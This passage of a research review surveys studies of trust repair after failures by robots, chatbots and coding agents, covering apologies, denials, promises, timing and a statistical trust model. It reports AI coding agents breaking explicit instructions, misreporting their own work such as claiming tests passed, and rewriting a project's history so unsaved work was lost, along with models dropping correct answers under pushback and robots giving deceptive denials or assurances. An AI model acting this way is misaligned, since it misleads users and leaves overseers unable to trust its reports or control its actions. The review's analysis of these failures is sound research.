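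If shared priorities matter, the evacuation message should work better than the polite one, and the equipment message should help mainly with players who ranked equipment highly. If people mostly want to know what to expect, the polite message should work as well as the evacuation message. If people care most about who is harmed, none of the reasons should help much once the player's character gets hurt. Players should also be able to fight the shared fires without the robot, though more slowly, so that the experiment can measure how much they rely on it. With eight groups, the experiment would need several hundred people rather than 38.

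### When the person still disagrees

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments in which a total of 3,596 people judged robots that had to break one norm to follow another. Explanations told them why the robot had acted, while justifications also told them which norms or values the action upheld. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. These people still blamed the robot for what it had done, but considered it capable of making trustworthy decisions in general.

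This may help explain why people reacted so badly to the guide's choice. "We had to keep moving" gives a cause but no value that would make the risk worthwhile. The guide might have done better if it had said that another team's lives depended on a quick report. The evacuation message came closer to a justification, because it mentioned a person in need and most people can supply the value themselves.

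But the participants in the justification experiments were observers, and people may find a robot's disagreement harder to forgive when it affects them directly. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) tested 20 people who were directly affected, though only mildly. Each participant solved a puzzle inside a line of red tape about a metre away, which the researchers had said no robot should cross. A Pepper robot then needed to come closer to scan their work. In two conditions it asked for permission, and in the other two it crossed the line without asking. In one condition of each pair, it also explained that it needed information for its next task.

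Trust was significantly higher when Pepper asked first (p < .001), but the explanation made no significant difference (p = .49). One participant said the reason might have reduced the discomfort, "but still I would not accept it as an action". The same person was offended and hesitated to show Pepper the drawing, which suggests disagreement can affect cooperation as well as ratings.

Giving reasons may still help, despite this result. Pepper cited its own task and did not say how the information would benefit anyone else, and one participant wanted to know what the information was for. When Pepper crossed without asking, it also explained itself only afterwards. Several participants said an explanation beforehand would have helped, even if the robot had still made the decision. The study also had only 20 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

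Asking works partly because it prevents the violation. If the person agrees, the robot has not overridden them, and if they refuse, it learns that their priorities differ before it acts. A robot that refuses an order can also offer another way to do what the person wanted. *When Robots Say No: The Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark* (2025) includes a scenario in which a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. In one of the responses that participants rate, the robot says that it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly.

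Because there may be no time to ask in an emergency, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues suggest that a robot state its priorities before the mission starts. Their participants learned only halfway through that their safety did not come first, which may have seemed dishonest and may be one reason why the robot's perceived integrity did not recover. The researchers expect that an earlier warning would have softened even the first reaction to the explosion, but they have not tested this. A warning would also let people object while the route could still be discussed. During the mission, participants could hear the guide but not reply, so those who disagreed with its choice could not change its goal.

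## Trust across repeated failures: experiments and a statistical model

A robot that stays in use will fail more than once, whether because its sensor is weak or because it prioritizes speed over its partner's safety. From the second failure on, its partner can compare what the robot said after the previous failure with what it did next. By then, an apology may seem insincere, and the robot may already have broken a promise to do better.

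### Three mistakes in the warehouse

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, studied a robot co-worker that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of the four fully restored people's ratings of the robot's overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore ratings of its benevolence, about equally well. Denial was the least effective response on every rating.

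Most of this makes sense. A robot that has made three mistakes has shown less ability than one that has made none, and no message changes that. A considerate message can still persuade people that the robot means well. Similarly, when Naderi and colleagues' robot apologised, its perceived warmth recovered more than its perceived competence.

The title implies that trust is beyond repair after a third failure. Robert describes three failures as a possible limit in *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news release about the 240-person experiment. But the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, as Esterwood acknowledged in a later summary. The experiment therefore can't show whether the first apology worked and the third did not, or whether no apology fully worked. To find a limit, researchers would have to compare people who had seen one, two, three and four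 mistakes. *When Robots Say No* adds that the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover.

Two related experiments measured trust just before and just after each mistake. The smaller one, *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), gave 100 people the familiar task of checking ten boxes, of which the third, sixth and ninth were wrong. Twenty people received each of the four responses, and another 20 worked with a robot that stayed silent. The silent robot lost about one point more trust each time than a robot that made no mistakes (1.08, 0.93 and 1.00), so the third mistake reduced trust about as much as the first.

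No message reliably reduced the damage. The five groups did not differ significantly after the first mistake (p = .063), the second (p = .30) or the third (p = .77). With groups of 20, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports similar difficulties across 22 studies.

The participants had also said beforehand how much they would enjoy working with a robot. After the second mistake, promises limited the loss of trust more among people who liked the idea than among people who did not. For those who liked it least, a promise may have been the worst response. Esterwood and Robert suggest that a promise reassures enthusiasts that they were right about robots, which spares them the discomfort of changing their minds.

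Attitude made no such difference after the first or third mistake. The researchers propose that people are still forming an opinion after one mistake, have formed it by the second and revise it after the third. They developed this explanation after seeing the results, having predicted that repairs would work best at the start. They also counted any rise in trust as zero, so their analysis could detect whether a message limited the loss of trust but not whether it left people more trusting than before. Esterwood later wrote that repairs significantly affected trust only after the second mistake, but the significant result there was that attitude changed how well the messages worked, not that they worked on average.

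The larger experiment, with 400 participants, tested whether repair depends on the kind of mind people see in a robot. Esterwood and Robert assigned 80 people to each of five conditions, in which the robot apologised, denied its mistakes, made promises, stayed silent or made no mistakes. Before the task, participants rated the robot's ability to feel things such as fear or regret, and its ability to plan and form intentions.

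Apologies limited the loss of trust better among people who thought the robot could feel. Denials showed a similar but weaker pattern, which did not differ reliably from the pattern for silence (p = .147). Promises worked no better or worse among people who thought the robot could feel. Believing that the robot had intentions made no detectable difference to how well any response worked, although Esterwood and Robert had expected promises to depend on that belief.

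This experiment is also a better test of whether repairs become less effective with repetition, because it had four times as many people in each group. Letting the effect of each response vary from one mistake to the next did not significantly improve the fit of the researchers' statistical model (p = .29), and trust fell slightly less after the second mistake than after the first. These results give little support to a limit at three, though they don't prove that a tenth apology would work as well as the first.

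In the news release, Esterwood advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair trust. That is sensible if repair means asking people to rely on the robot again, because a robot that hasn't mastered the task will still fail them. But the robot should still admit each error when it happens, since the tangram experiment showed that its partner can end up correcting the wrong thing if it says nothing.

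### Promises that the next failure breaks

In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), a robot repeatedly gave conflicting verbal and nonverbal information. It then apologised, and some versions of the apology added a warning or a promise to improve. People trusted the robot significantly less when it broke its promise than when it gave a general apology.

Nesset and colleagues' result is a reason to leave the promise out of an apology if the robot is likely to fail again. It does not show that a broken promise is worse than no response, because they compared it with an apology, not with silence. A follow-up, *Broken Trust*, replaced the robot with a human actor and found that the same kind of repeated failure significantly lowered trust in a person too.

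Harland and colleagues describe another experiment in which trust rose at first when a system promised to improve. When its performance stayed the same, people became frustrated and rated its apologies poorly. Measuring trust only right after the promise would have made the promise look successful.

Promises did better in the warehouse, perhaps because the robot did not fail again right away. In the version with mistakes at boxes 3, 6 and 9, the robot got the box after each promise right, so a participant who took the promise literally would have seen the robot keep it. In Nagy's coin game, Pepper failed in the next round. An experiment could test this explanation by keeping the number of mistakes the same and varying how soon each one follows a promise.

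Giving people a reason to believe the promise may also help. Esterwood and Robert cite an experiment in which a promise had no effect alone but restored trust when it came with an explanation. "I'll scan the next label twice" is more useful than "I'll do better" because it describes a change the person can check and does not guarantee a result the robot cannot control.

### Apologising now or at the next decision

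Most experimenters have the robot speak straight after its mistake. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) compared this with waiting until the person next had to decide whether to trust the robot. In a simulated office, a robot guided participants to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour around another room. A fire alarm then went off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed towards an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about equally far away.

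In the emergency, 71 percent of people followed the robot if it had earlier taken the direct route, but only 24 percent did if it had taken a detour. The researchers then had robots that had taken the detour apologise or promise to be a better guide, either on arrival at the meeting room or during the emergency. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018), a follow-up by two members of the same research group, reports the combined results. 40 percent of people followed the robot when the message came on arrival, and 79 percent did when it came during the emergency.

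Only the late messages significantly improved on no repair. However, the difference between early and late messages was significant for promises (p = .003) but not for apologies (p = .089). Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to be a better guide "next time" is vague because there may never be a next time, whereas "this time" refers to the decision at hand.

Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment with variations. In one, they shortened the survey between the detour and the emergency. In another, they used no alarm or visible timer and just asked people to leave the building. The table shows how many people followed the robot.

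| Situation | Early message | Late message |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 23% | 70% |
| Emergency, shorter survey | 33% | 58% |
| No emergency | 42% | 50% |

The first row reproduces the original effect. Shortening the survey brought the two figures closer together, which is consistent with people gradually forgetting both the apology and the mistake, but neither figure changed significantly. Without an emergency, timing made no significant difference (p = .444). The timing of a robot's apology may therefore matter less to a warehouse worker with time to check each box than to someone looking for a way out of a fire.

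The time people had to read the late message also seemed to matter. Sixty-eight percent followed the robot when the message stayed on screen for five seconds, compared with 53 percent when it disappeared after three. Nayyar and Wagner conclude that people need to take in the message before it can influence them.

The timing effect may also be inflated because both experiments excluded people who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards. Someone who ran straight for the exit sign could easily have missed a late message above the robot and been excluded. The follow-up recruited about 60 people for its standard late condition. Of the 33 who remained, 23 (70 percent) had followed the robot. If everyone missing had ignored it, the true share would be 38 percent. That is an extreme assumption, but the exclusions make it hard to say how much timing matters.

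Robinette and colleagues advise that a robot wait until the next decision about trust to address a mistake. This may get more people to follow the robot, but it gives them less time to consider whether they should. One late message in the original experiment, "This exit is closer," was not really true, but it worked, and participants did not try to check it. Following the robot did them no harm in the simulation because the exits were about equally close, but in a real fire the same message from a lost robot could kill someone.

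Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that explanations also made people more likely to follow a robot whose directions conflicted with the movement of a crowd. It might be safer for a robot to admit its detour at once and then, at the next decision, give only information it has evidence for. Neither timing experiment tested a robot that spoke at both points.

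### A model in which trust is high or low

The warehouse experiments show how trust changed after three mistakes, but not how successes, failures and messages might combine to affect it over weeks of work. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model for this purpose in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, using data from 16 people who each completed 60 simulated deliveries of medicine in a hospital.

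Before each delivery, the participant chose between sending a robot on its own and driving it by remote control. Easy deliveries went to one room and hard ones to several. The participant also counted coloured shapes, which stood in for counting medicines. When sent on its own, the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, whether the delivery was easy or hard. When it failed, an administrator reported the failure and the robot gave one of four kinds of message.

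Mangalindan and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a standard method for inferring something unobserved from a sequence of observations. Here the observations are the participant's choices and the unobserved state is trust, which can only be high or low. The model has three parts:

1. A starting probability that trust is high.
2. The probability that a person sends the robot, given their current trust and the difficulty of the delivery.
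3. The probability that trust changes before the next delivery, given what the person chose, whether the robot succeeded and what it said if it failed.

A computer then searches for the probabilities that best account for the recorded choices. By these estimates, people with high trust always sent the robot on easy deliveries and sent it on hard ones 91 percent of the time. People with low trust sent it 51 percent of the time on easy deliveries and 46 percent on hard ones, so "low trust" here means choosing almost at random rather than refusing to use the robot.

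The next table gives the estimated effect of each message after a failure.

| Message | Example | Chance that high trust survives | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery." | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery" | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | A smudge on the cameras had confused it, and staff had cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again" | 0.74 | 0.10 |
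| Apology with promise | "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was best at keeping existing trust but never won back lost trust. The long explanation was the best of the four at winning back trust, perhaps because it reported a remedy. A successful delivery was about twice as effective as the long explanation, turning low trust into high trust with a probability of 0.21, and high trust always stayed high after a success.

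Driving the robot by hand did not raise low trust, and it turned high trust into low trust with a probability of 0.86. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that people disliked driving it. A simpler possibility is that people who take over have already begun to lose trust, and the change appears in the model one delivery late.

To check whether the hidden state represents trust, the team asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. The model's estimates rose with these ratings, which is encouraging. However, the model has only two states, so it cannot represent someone who gradually loses trust in the robot.

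The model's predictions also depend only on the current state. If trust is high, a fifth failure has the same effect as a first, so the model cannot represent a three-strike limit. It can still produce a similar result by chance. On easy deliveries, if the robot always denies fault, the probability that high trust stays high through three failures in a row is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or 68 percent. If the robot always apologises and promises, the probability is 30 percent.

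### How often trust would be high in the long run

One can also use the estimates to calculate how much of the time a person would trust a robot that always used the same kind of message. This calculation is not in Mangalindan and colleagues' paper. It assumes that every delivery is easy and that their estimates hold indefinitely.

Trust can rise only if a person with low trust sends the robot, which happens 51 percent of the time. The robot may then succeed (0.75) and restore trust (0.21), or fail (0.25) and restore trust with its message. The probability of a rise at each delivery is therefore:

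a = 0.51 × (0.75 × 0.21 + 0.25 × recovery)

A person with high trust always sends the robot, so trust falls only if the robot fails and trust does not survive:

b = 0.25 × (1 − survival)

In the long run, rises and falls must balance, which happens when the share of time spent in high trust is a / (a + b). For denial, a is 0.51 × 0.75 × 0.21, or about 0.080, and b is 0.25 × 0.12, or 0.030. The share is therefore 0.080 / 0.110, or about 0.73. The other messages give lower shares:

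| Message | Long-run share of high trust | Average points per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.73 | 14.8 |
| Short explanation | 0.65 | 15.5 |
| Long explanation | 0.59 | 16.0 |
| Apology with promise | 0.51 | 16.7 |

The long explanation helps restore trust, but not enough to make up for the extra trust it loses at each failure. Most recoveries come from later successes, which do not depend on what the robot says.

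### Trust that costs points

In the table, points fall as trust rises. A successful delivery by the robot earned the participant 50 points, a failed one cost 100, and driving the robot by hand earned 30. Sending a robot that succeeded 75 percent of the time therefore earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half of what driving it by hand earned. The message that best preserved trust also kept participants relying on the robot when they would have earned more, on average, by driving it themselves.

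Sending the robot was worthwhile only if its success rate *p* satisfied 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 30, which requires a success rate above about 87 percent. Low trust was therefore closer to calibrated trust in this task, and participants started with low trust, which had an estimated probability of 0.94 at the first delivery. The researchers attribute this to the participants' age (the median was 35) and to failures during the practice trials. Those failures were good evidence that the robot was not reliable enough.

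The score did not include the effort of driving the robot. Everyone received $12 for about an hour's work, so some participants may have been happy to give up points for an easier session. But their instructions were to maximise their score, and the effort saved would have to be worth 17.5 points per delivery to justify sending the robot. In a real hospital, that comparison would depend on how busy the staff were and what happened when a patient's medicine did not arrive.

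People also misjudged when the robot was likely to fail. They sent it less often on hard deliveries, although it was just as reliable on those as on easy ones. A message stating the robot's success rate could have corrected both mistakes, but none of the four messages did.

Low trust becomes a problem if the robot later improves. If an update raised its success rate to 95 percent, sending it would earn an average of 42.5 points. Someone with low trust would still drive it by hand on about half of the easy deliveries, and those deliveries would not show them that it had improved. Under the same estimates, a success would restore high trust after about ten deliveries on average. Esterwood describes the same risk in the news release, saying that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may not get the chance to show it. A message that persuaded people to try the robot again would then help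 them.

Kalluri's (2026) computer simulation in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* produced a similar split between trust and performance. Simulated teams with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust of any scenario (73.2) but completed only 33.4 percent of their tasks, the lowest rate. Teams in a "trust recovery" scenario had the lowest trust (38.2) and the highest productivity. No people took part, so these results reflect the simulation's rules rather than how real teams behave.

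The delivery experiment is too small to show which message a designer should choose. Its 16 participants made 60 deliveries each, for a total of 960. If they had sent the robot every time, about 240 deliveries would have failed, or 60 for each kind of message. The real number was lower because participants drove the robot themselves on some deliveries. If trust had been high before 30 of the failures for each kind of message, the difference between denial and apology would be about six cases. The recovery rates of 0.10 and 0.04 would correspond to about three cases and one case.

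The experiment also had no condition in which the robot said nothing, so the estimates cannot show that any message was better than none. Every trial introduced a robot with a new name, to stop participants from associating one robot with several styles of message. Participants therefore never saw whether a robot kept its promise not to fail again, and because their next decision concerned a different robot, the experiment measured trust in the whole fleet. This may give denial an advantage, because a participant who believes that nobody was there to receive one delivery has no reason to doubt the next robot, whereas a power problem that one robot admits to might affect them all.

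### When a denial deceives

Denial was the worst response in the three-strikes experiment and the best at keeping trust in the hospital task. This is probably because the warehouse workers could check the serial number, whereas participants in the hospital task knew only that a delivery had failed, so "no one was there" was a plausible excuse. The difference fits Kim and colleagues' view that denial needs doubt to work, although they predicted that denial would have the advantage after integrity failures, not competence failures.

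If so, denial works best where a lie is hardest to detect. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial that conceals the robot's own fault. They see no ethical problem with a robot truthfully denying a mistake and explaining what went wrong, as a human colleague might. A nurse who hears that the room number was wrong can correct it, whereas a needless apology would mislead the nurse about the cause.

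However, a robot can truthfully deny fault only if it knows what happened. A robot that denies fault for every failure will sometimes be right by luck, but it still claims knowledge it does not have. When it cannot identify the cause, it should say so. Whom a denial blames also matters. "The problem was with the room info given to me" implicates whoever entered the information, who may not be there to reply.

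Even an accurate denial can leave people trusting the system too much. If a quarter of deliveries fail because the robot is given the wrong room numbers, it is not at fault, but patients still go without their medicine. The person deciding whether to send the robot needs to know how often deliveries fail, whoever is at fault.

Apologies and explanations can also deceive people. In the hospital task, robots that apologized or gave long explanations told participants that the failure would not happen again or that a fix was under way, but they kept failing a quarter of the time. A real robot that said this without improving would mislead people as much as one that falsely denied a mistake. Esterwood and Robert's larger warehouse experiment suggests that designers could make apologies more effective by making robots seem able to feel. The researchers warn that this may be deceptive, and that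 a successful repair can lead people to trust a robot that cannot do the job.

Mangalindan and colleagues plan to use their model to choose a robot's responses in real time, so it matters what the program is set to maximise. On their estimates for easy deliveries, a program that maximised trust would choose denial, while one that maximised the participant's score would choose the apology with a promise, because it loses the most trust. Neither goal requires the message to be true. A program free to send any truthful message would do better to tell people that the robot fails one delivery in four and that, for now, they would score more by driving it themselves.

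## Studies of chatbots and AI assistants

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, its apology and correction arrive together as text, and the user may not know whether the second answer is any better than the first. Someone working with a warehouse robot can see whether it fetches the right box after apologizing. But people already use AI assistants for real work, so researchers can study logs of that work as well as run experiments.

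### Blame and comfort from an AI doctor

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, ran a scenario survey with 512 people in China. Participants imagined asking an AI doctor how much fish oil to take and read a reply that conflicted with what they already knew. The AI doctor then responded in one of eight ways, which combined three choices:

- Blame: it had retrieved inaccurate information, or the user had not told it enough.
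- Support: it gave detailed advice on doses, with links, or it expressed warmth and understanding.
- Appearance: it looked like a human doctor, or the conversation appeared in an ordinary ChatGPT window.

Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the bad advice and rose to 3.88 after the response, so about a third of the lost trust came back. Every group received a response, so the study can't show how much trust would have come back without one. The table gives average trust after each response.

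| Blame and support | Chat window | Human-like doctor |
|---|---|---|
| System at fault, information | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| System at fault, comfort | 3.82 | 4.13 |
| User at fault, information | 3.36 | 3.73 |
| User at fault, comfort | 3.61 | 4.38 |

In the plain chat window, trust was higher when the system took the blame (3.96 against 3.49), which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accepting all the blame works best after a competence failure. With a human-like doctor, trust hardly depended on who got the blame. But the human-like doctor appeared only after the bad advice, so those participants saw a change in appearance as well as a new message. The effects were also small, with blame, support and appearance each accounting for less than 2 percent of the variation in trust.

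Participants most trusted the human-like AI doctor that blamed the user and offered comfort. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI doctors need not always take full responsibility. That is reasonable if the user left something out, but in this study the same conversation came before both explanations, so the blame did not depend on what the user had said. Even after being comforted, a user would still need to know how much fish oil to take.

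### A chatbot as friend or servant

Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, used a laboratory game to measure reliance as well as reported trust. In each of seven rounds, 132 students in Shanghai received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to invest on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. Hidden human operators typed Tobi's messages from a script. Tobi spoke to 67 students as a friend and to 65 as a servant who called them "Master". The investments lost money in rounds 4 and 6, and Tobi announced these losses with "Uh-oh, friend!" or "Regrettably, Master!", so the study compares two styles of conversation rather than two kinds of repair.

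After the first loss, trust ratings fell by 1.53 points out of 10 with the friend and by 2.58 with the servant. Investments fell by similar amounts in both groups. Neither measure recovered faster with the friend, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that the friendly style helped to repair trust. They support only the narrower claim that it reduced the initial drop in trust ratings.

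The first loss also reduced rated trust much more than reliance. Across both groups, rated trust fell by a quarter, from 8.23 to 6.18, while the next investment fell by only 7 percent, from 76 coins to 71. Rated trust rose to 7.34 after one successful round, much as success restored trust in Violette and colleagues' robots. Students were right to keep most of their coins invested, since Tobi's advice made money in five of the seven rounds.

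### What developers do when a coding agent goes wrong

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands for software developers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. It used a language model to help identify 16,118 breakdowns in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

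The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38 percent of the breakdowns and misread what the developer wanted in 27 percent, for example by building an endlessly scrolling page for someone who wanted numbered pages. In 23 percent, it misreported its own work, such as by claiming that tests had succeeded. Faulty code accounted for only 18 percent. A breakdown could fall into more than one category. Goal mismatches, which few robot experiments have studied, therefore seem to account for much of what goes wrong in this kind of work.

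In 90.5 percent of the breakdowns, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust. Another 8.4 percent caused easily reversible damage, and eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

It is harder to tell from the logs whether the next attempt succeeded. Only 9.3 percent of the breakdowns reached a resolution that was visible in the conversation. Some of the others may also have been resolved, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. Of the 1,504 visible resolutions, 91.5 percent came after the developer pushed back, 5.5 percent came when the developer took over, and 3.0 percent came when the agent corrected itself. The last figure is probably too low, since developers have nothing to object to when an agent fixes its error quickly. For malformed commands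 and wrong file paths, which tend to produce an error message, self-correction accounted for about 20 percent of the visible resolutions.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 real sessions and counted every correction, rejection or report of a failure. Developers pushed back in one of these ways after about 46 percent of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. Tang and colleagues found far fewer problems, about one breakdown for every 20 turns in sessions run from the command line. They counted only well-supported cases of misalignment, whereas the SWE-chat count can include requests to change work that followed the instructions. The studies are not independent, because Tang and colleagues included an earlier release of SWE-chat, and both cover only developers who made their logs public.

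Developers in SWE-chat often pushed back on the agents, but a language model that rated the success of each session from 0 to 100 gave 87.5 percent of them at least 50. About 59 percent of the code the agents wrote remained in the version the developer saved to the project. Most repair in these logs therefore seems to depend on developers noticing problems and pointing them out.

A correction may not last beyond the session. Breakdowns occurred in 52 percent of sessions that followed a session with a breakdown on the same project, compared with 34 percent of those that followed a session without one. Some projects may be harder than others, but many assistants also start each session afresh. In a controlled test reported in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a researcher's prompt challenged harmful replies from six models in more than 6,500 cases, and the models acknowledged the harm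 and accepted the criticism every time. None of those corrections could affect a new session. An assistant that starts afresh cannot keep a promise that an error won't happen again unless someone saves the correction where the assistant will read it in the next session.

### Three apologies that look alike

An assistant that apologises after a user objects may then fix a wrong answer, repeat it, or withdraw a correct one. A user who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell which has happened.

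*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names London as the capital of the UK, then apologises and switches to Edinburgh when the user calls this false. In the paper's controlled test, 14 models gave 32,340 replies to scripted challenges. A third of the replies contained an apology, and in 58.7 percent of these the model left its original claim unchanged.

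That figure is not the rate at which models apologise and then repeat an error, because about 96 percent of their first answers to factual questions were right. A model that apologised and stood by its answer was therefore usually right to stand by it, though the apology was confusing. The share of replies that abandoned the original claim ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2 to 40 percent for DeepSeek 7B. An apology from these models was a better sign of the user's tone than of a mistake. For the same answer, the apology rate rose from 22.5 percent after a mildly worded challenge to 42.4 percent after a strongly worded one.

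In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) measured how often five older models repeated errors or withdrew right answers, in a controlled test on maths problems where the right answers were known. They challenged each answer in three ways: by asking the model "Are you sure?", by asking whether it was sure of that specific answer, and by suggesting 36, which was always wrong. They tracked the models' answers but not their apologies. The table gives the range across the three challenges for four of the models, on problems that had a solution.

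| Model | Right answers withdrawn | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5–0.8% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 0.3–3.0% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7–2.0% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 31–43% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 repeated the same wrong answer more than 70 percent of the time. Claude did so 57 to 59 percent of the time and often replaced one wrong answer with another, though it made only about 50 errors in all. DeepSeek fixed most of its errors but also gave up about a third of its right answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls fixing a wrong answer "progressive sycophancy" and giving up a right one "regressive sycophancy". Rates of regressive sycophancy also vary widely among small models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback without a reason overturned 0.8 to 38.6 percent of the answers that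 three models had otherwise given consistently.

Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for when an empty challenge is worth making. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right, fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones when challenged, and withdraws a share *k* of the right ones. Its accuracy then changes by:

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Challenging every answer a model gives raises its accuracy only if *a*, the share of questions it first got right, is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it fixes and *k* is the share of right answers it withdraws. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, got 66 percent of multiple-choice questions right, fixed 43.2 percent of its errors and withdrew 13.6 percent of its right answers. Its threshold was therefore 76 percent, and challenging it raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. Even Claude's best figures in the maths test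 (23.5 percent fixed, 1.7 percent withdrawn) put its threshold at about 93 percent. It had already answered 98 percent correctly, so asking "Are you sure?" after every answer would have made it slightly less accurate.

Longer replies also helped Qwen3-4B correct itself. It fixed 43.2 percent of its errors when it could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 12.3 percent when limited to 96, which left too little room to work through the question again. Another model in the same study, OLMo-2, opened about 80 percent of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", but withdrew only 20 percent of its correct answers.

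### What it takes to get a fix

Some errors persist through repeated vague objections. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes 81 trivia questions that one small model answered incorrectly both at first and after one challenge. Challenging it again fixed one answer at the next turn and three after several more. Asking the questions in a fresh chat fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording, though a user who already knows the answer has little reason to ask the model. When the user let it decline to answer, the model did so for 94 percent of these questions, but also for 62 percent of those it had answered correctly.

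In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) ran a similar test on agents that act for a user. They collected real errors that agents had made, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and restored each task to the moment just after the error. Twelve models then continued the tasks, sometimes with a simulated user. A full recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and, where there was a user, telling them about the error. The table shows how often the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, and all 12 models together recovered fully.

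| What the agent learned about the error | Best model: corrected / fully recovered | All models: corrected / fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% / 16% | 2% / 2% |
| That there was one | 21% / 15% | 2% / 2% |
| Where it was | 27% / 16% | 2% / 2% |
| What was wrong and how to repair it | 43% / 27% | 11% / 5% |

The 129 errors behind these rates include 15 that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which the researchers knew of no fix. Most models were also dealing with another model's error, which may be harder to recognise than their own. But even when a fix existed, a notice alone helped little.

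Admitting an error and correcting it were separate abilities. In the customer-service tasks, one small model, gpt-oss-20b, told the user about the error in 61 percent of runs when it had a repair plan, but corrected none of the errors. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74 percent of runs, and no other model did so in more than 6 percent.

This may explain why pushback achieves more in the coding logs than in tests with empty challenges. A developer who asks for numbered pages has already described most of the repair. Specific instructions can still fail. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a controlled test of ten models in which a user rejected a proposal or replaced a requirement partway through a conversation. When models failed tasks that they had got right without the change, the rejected proposal reappeared in 59.6 percent of answers and the replaced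 requirement in 31.0 percent.

### Can a model explain its own error?

An explanation that names the wrong cause can lead the user to fix the wrong thing. Language models can write a plausible reason for an error without any record of what caused it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares this to confabulation, in which some patients with brain damage, and also healthy people, sincerely give false reasons for what they did. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about models' explanations, but it can't show how often they are wrong.

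In Brianne Lee's *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and genders. In 603 sessions, the models then saw the correct labels and explained their choices. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, with 68 of its 114 explanations mentioning stereotypes. It was also the least accurate model in the basic version of the task (23 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing) and the most confident.

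Some of this pattern is to be expected, because a model that makes more errors has more of them to acknowledge. But GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25 percent, and mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations. Self-criticism in these models seems to reflect a habit of style more than insight. The study used only three texts and did not establish what caused any of the errors.

Models can also justify an error instead of acknowledging it. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models were asked to explain actions that were demonstrably wrong. Two fluently justified the action in 16 of 20 cases, and the third in 19. The request invited a justification, so asking first whether the action was right might have produced better answers.

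None of these experiments compared a model's explanation with a known cause. A researcher could do that by planting an error, such as an outdated price in one of several documents, and checking whether the model's explanation identifies that document as the source of its wrong total. Real users can rarely check an explanation this way. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27 percent of the breakdowns from the logs, and the share was nearly half for breakdowns in which the agent reported its own work inaccurately. Users therefore have reason to treat an assistant's account of why it failed as a guess, and to give more weight to things they can verify, such as the output of a test.

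### What carries over from robots

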